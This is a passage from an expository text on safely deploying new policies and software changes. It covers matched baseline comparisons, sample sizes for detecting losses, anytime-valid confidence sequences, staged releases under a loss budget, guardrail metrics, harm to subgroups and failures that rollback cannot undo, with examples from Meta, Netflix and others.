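
Meta does this for software changes, as KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*. As a change spreads across Meta's servers, an automatic system compares the servers that have it with a matched group that doesn't, on measures such as error rates. The system can also apply fixed limits, but the comparison works better for problems that develop slowly or depend on traffic, because it accounts for daily and weekly patterns.

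The two groups have to come from the same period. Suppose two equally good pages share 10,000 visitors a week. In the first week, 10% of visitors see the new page, and both pages have a click rate of 0.5. In the second week, half see the new page, and both pages have a click rate of 0.3. Over both weeks, the new page's click rate is 0.33 and the old page's is 0.43, only because most of the new page's visitors came in the bad week. Comparing the pages within each week and then averaging the differences avoids this error. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into experiments that continually add and remove options. There is always a control group, and every change starts a new random assignment whose probabilities stay fixed until the next change.

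In a decision process, the groups also need separate states. If a single pump alternates between the learner's policy and the baseline, wear from the learner's policy lowers the baseline's rewards too, so the measured loss is smaller than the true loss. A company with several pumps can avoid this by keeping some of them on the baseline throughout.

### How long a loss goes unnoticed

Suppose 10% of a website's visitors click, and a new policy reduces that by a twentieth, to 9.5%. A common rule of thumb for the number of visitors needed in each group is

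n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the click rate and d is the drop. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the policies are equally good. Here n is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.005², or 57,600. By then the group on the new policy has lost 57,600 × 0.005 = 288 clicks, and one such drop in five still escapes detection.

| Relative drop | Visitors needed per group | Clicks lost by then |
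|---|---|---|
| 50% | 576 | 29 |
| 10% | 14,400 | 144 |
| 5% | 57,600 | 288 |
| 1% | 1,440,000 | 1,440 |

Smaller drops in performance cause a larger total loss before anyone notices them, because halving the drop halves the loss per visitor but quadruples the number of visitors needed to detect it.

The table assumes that half of all visitors stay on the baseline. If the share is f, the company loses 144/f clicks before it detects a 5% drop, which is 1,440 clicks for a baseline group of 10% and 14,400 for one of 1%. A larger baseline group forgoes more clicks when the new policy is good, but not many more. If the new policy's click rate is 5% higher than the baseline's, keeping 10% of visitors on the baseline forgoes one click per 2,000 visitors.

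With a 10% tolerance, the floor here is a 9% click rate, so a drop to 9.5% is acceptable but a drop to 8.5% is not. To detect a drop to 8.5%, the company compares the new policy's click rate with 0.9 times the baseline group's, which takes about 48,000 visitors per group. By then the new policy has lost about 720 clicks, 240 more than the floor allows. If the floor has to hold until the alarm, the company must keep those 240 clicks of its exploration budget in reserve.

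### Looking at the results every day

These calculations assume that the company looks at the results once. A manager worried about losses will look every day, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated two groups with no real difference and tested them 100 times as they grew from 10 to 1,000 people each. An ordinary 5% test found a difference at some point in 37.6% of the runs. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

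A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

P(the true difference lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval gives this guarantee for only one value of n, chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the company can check the interval after every visitor and raise the alarm as soon as it lies entirely below the floor, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ.

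The intervals have to be wider to allow for this. In Adobe's version, they extend

√(2(1 + 1/x) ln(√(1 + x)/δ))

standard errors in each direction, where x is proportional to the number of observations. The company picks the constant of proportionality to make the intervals tightest, relative to ordinary ones, at a sample size of its choice, which corresponds to x ≈ 8. For δ = 0.05, the widths in standard errors are:

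| Observations, relative to the chosen size | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.96 | 3.85 |
| The chosen size | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| Ten times | 1.96 | 3.24 |
| A hundred times | 1.96 | 3.56 |

It takes about 2.4 times as much data to match the ordinary interval's width at the chosen size. Maharaj and colleagues likewise report needing two to three times as large a sample for the same chance of detecting an effect. Their formula is only approximately valid when there are few observations, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives versions that hold at every sample size.

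In return, the company catches large losses early. Suppose it planned for 57,600 visitors per group and the new policy halves the click rate. If it waited for the planned end, it would lose 2,880 clicks. With a confidence sequence, it would typically detect the drop after about 2,000 visitors per group, having lost about 100 clicks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports similar gains at Netflix, where sequential tests on new versions of its app detected one fault after about 65 seconds and another after 11. The existing single-look tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

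Of 2,089 experiments on Adobe's platform, 308 were significant by an ordinary test but not by a confidence sequence. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been real effects that the confidence sequence's intervals were too wide to detect.

If the test has a fixed end date, the company can plan its looks in advance and lose less power. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) tried this on about 2,000 experiments at Meta, with a look every day from the fifth day on. The average test took 7.97 days instead of 14. The analysis had to correct for the same people returning day after day, because ten days of their data contain less information than ten days of data from new visitors. If the results of any two days had a correlation of 0.5, ten days would contain only as much information as 1.8 independent days. A company that ignored this would think its estimates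 were far more precise than they are.

An alarm also has to lead to action. KL and colleagues report that engineers stop investigating checks that often fire without cause. Over a year, Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% by measuring each check's record, improving the default checks and letting engineers replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data. The paper doesn't report what share of faults the checks missed. Perini and colleagues found that people often hesitate after a signal to stop, and recommend that software carry out the decision.

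### Releasing in stages

A phased release gives a new policy to a small share of users and increases that share as the evidence improves. This limits the loss while the company knows least about the policy. Detecting a 5% drop takes 320,000 visitors whether 10% or 90% of them get the new policy, but the company loses about 160 clicks in the first case and 1,440 in the second.

Many release schedules are fixed in advance. Apple's App Store, for instance, spreads an update over seven days. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from a loss budget B. The loss is what the users on the new version would have earned the company under the old version, minus what they actually earned it. It must stay below B with probability 1 − δ. Before each stage, the algorithm takes these steps:

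1. Use the results so far to estimate the average reward of both versions, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. Predict the total loss, including earlier stages, if m more users get the new version.
3. Find the largest m for which the chance of exceeding B is within this stage's share of δ. With ten stages and δ = 5%, an equal share is 0.51%.
4. Give the new version to that many users, up to half of those in the stage. If no m qualifies, give it to nobody.

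In one of their simulations, each stage had 500 users, B was 500 and individual rewards had a variance of 10. The algorithm started with almost no information, so it treated the average reward of each version as uncertain by about 10 in either direction. The predicted loss for the first stage then has a mean of zero and a variance of 200m² + 20m, and the rule requires

2.57√(200m² + 20m) ≤ 500,

which allows 13 users. If their results suggest that the new version loses 1 unit per user, the second stage can have about 140 users. If they suggest no difference, it can have about 205.

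Li, Mao and Bojinov tested an algorithm that plans each stage of a release under a loss budget. They ran 5,000 simulations for each of four kinds of reward, and the loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of them, against the 5% allowed. The algorithm failed when the new version got worse with every stage, because it plans each stage from the average of the earlier ones. They also compared the algorithm's schedule with that of a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had worked without an explicit budget, but their schedule was close to the one the algorithm chose when it saved part of its budget for later stages.

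At Meta, a change usually goes first to a test system that receives copies of real traffic, then to a few servers or a small region, and then more widely. Automatic checks run at each step, and if one fails, most systems restore the previous version on the affected servers.

### When the baseline or the environment changes

Phased release and monitoring can both miss a breach of the floor if the company uses an outdated value for the baseline. Suppose Zonlex set its floor at 0.45, which was 90% of the old page's click rate of 0.5. A new advertising campaign then brings keener visitors, and the old page would now get 0.6. The floor should now be 0.54, so a new page with a click rate of 0.52 is below it, even though it passes the check against 0.45. Zonlex can detect the change by comparing the stored baseline value with the recent click rate of the visitors who still see the old page. If the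 two no longer match, it can recalculate the floor from that group's recent results.

The environment can also change in ways that make the learner's own knowledge out of date, so that a policy that used to beat the baseline no longer does. The difference between the groups then shrinks, but a running average takes time to reflect this. If a policy earns 5% more than the baseline for 100 days and then 10% less, its average advantage doesn't reach zero for another 50 days. That delay is acceptable under a cumulative floor, but for a floor on each episode, the company also needs to compare the groups over just the recent days.

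Retraining the policy on new data makes things worse if the apparent change is really a fault in the data. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that retrains prediction models only when a detector signals a change, enough true labels have arrived and the model has measurably become worse. Otherwise it can alert a person. Each retrained model must pass two trial stages, and the system restores the old model if a trial fails or the data look corrupted.

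Removing the trial stages improved the overall score on 11 of 13 data streams when each retraining lowered the score by no more than one wrong prediction would. With larger penalties for retraining, the full system scored higher on four streams than all three alternatives: never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every signal. On a stream designed to test corrupted data, it restored old models as intended but still scored lower than simple retraining. A company with a performance floor may still want the trial stages, because the score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties, so a short, deep drop counted for no more than a long, shallow one.

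### Rewards that arrive late or miss the harm

If visitors take up to two weeks to buy and 10,000 a day see a new page, 140,000 people will have seen it before the first day's results are complete. If the page lowers the purchase rate from 10% to 9.5%, those people will make 700 fewer purchases.

Early results can also favor the worse policy. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives an example dataset in which one customer would spend 0.69 at time 1.48 with the new treatment, or 1.20 at time 19.49 without it. Between those times, the treatment appears to have gained a sale. A warning sign is a new policy that does well among recent visitors but badly among those who came a month ago. The paper's confidence sequences for the difference in money received so far remain valid in a changing environment,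 but they can't show what will arrive later. The company should wait until each visitor has had the full two weeks before judging the policy. Until then, its budget should count unfinished exploratory rewards at their lowest plausible value.

Some harm never appears in the reward. Netflix measures how long a video takes to start, but only for videos that do start, so a bug that made the slowest ones fail would improve the average. Netflix also counts successful starts, and a fall in that count revealed the bug that the test caught in 11 seconds. Even when a measure covers every case, its average can hide harm, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays, including the rare very long ones.

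The sign of this failure is that the reward stays steady while complaints or other measures get worse. The usual remedy is to add guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not deteriorate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes Spotify's rule, which requires a change to pass every guardrail. Adding more guardrails therefore doesn't make it easier to approve a bad change. But if any one metric can trigger a rollback, adding metrics makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering a rollback, so each metric needs a stricter threshold.

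### Losses that fall on one group

Suppose 90% of Zonlex's visitors click on a new page at a rate of 0.52, and the other 10%, who use an old browser, click at a rate of 0.2. The average is 0.488, above the floor of 0.45, but the page has lost 60% of the clicks from the smaller group.

Tests on the average effect often miss harm to a small share of participants. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. When the treatment harmed 10% of them, the trial stopped less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was as large as one standard deviation. Averaged over all participants, a harm of that size is a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 1.6 standard errors at the halfway check, and the test requires 2.37 to stop the trial. Among the harmed participants alone, it would be about 5 standard errors.

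If the company knows which groups matter, it can set a floor for each, although a group with a tenth of the traffic takes ten times as long to provide the same evidence. Adam and colleagues designed CLASH for cases where nobody knows the groups beforehand. For each participant, it uses data from the others to estimate how likely the treatment is to cause harm, and it gives more weight in the statistical test to participants the treatment probably harms. In a real experiment with 500,000 users, a software update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions. CLASH stopped the experiment after 40,000 participants, while an ordinary statistical test needed 60,000. CLASH works less well with very small samples or hundreds of participant characteristics.

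### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring limits losses only if the company can return to the baseline, and a command to restore the old version can't reach a machine that has crashed or lost its connection. KL and colleagues cite two failures. In October 2021, a routine change to Meta's network made all its services unreachable for six hours. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

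Sending the update to 1% of those computers first would have limited the crash to about 85,000 of them, if someone had stopped the release in time. But a small first stage may miss a rarer fault. If an update destroys one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has a 90% chance of missing the fault.

The average reward may not reveal a problem early, but engineers can look for other signs, such as increasing wear or a baseline that takes longer to recover after each experiment. Before releasing a new version, they can also rehearse the return to the baseline, using a route that still works when the new version has failed. Rollback cannot repair some kinds of damage, so engineers need to ban the learner from the states that cause them before it starts.
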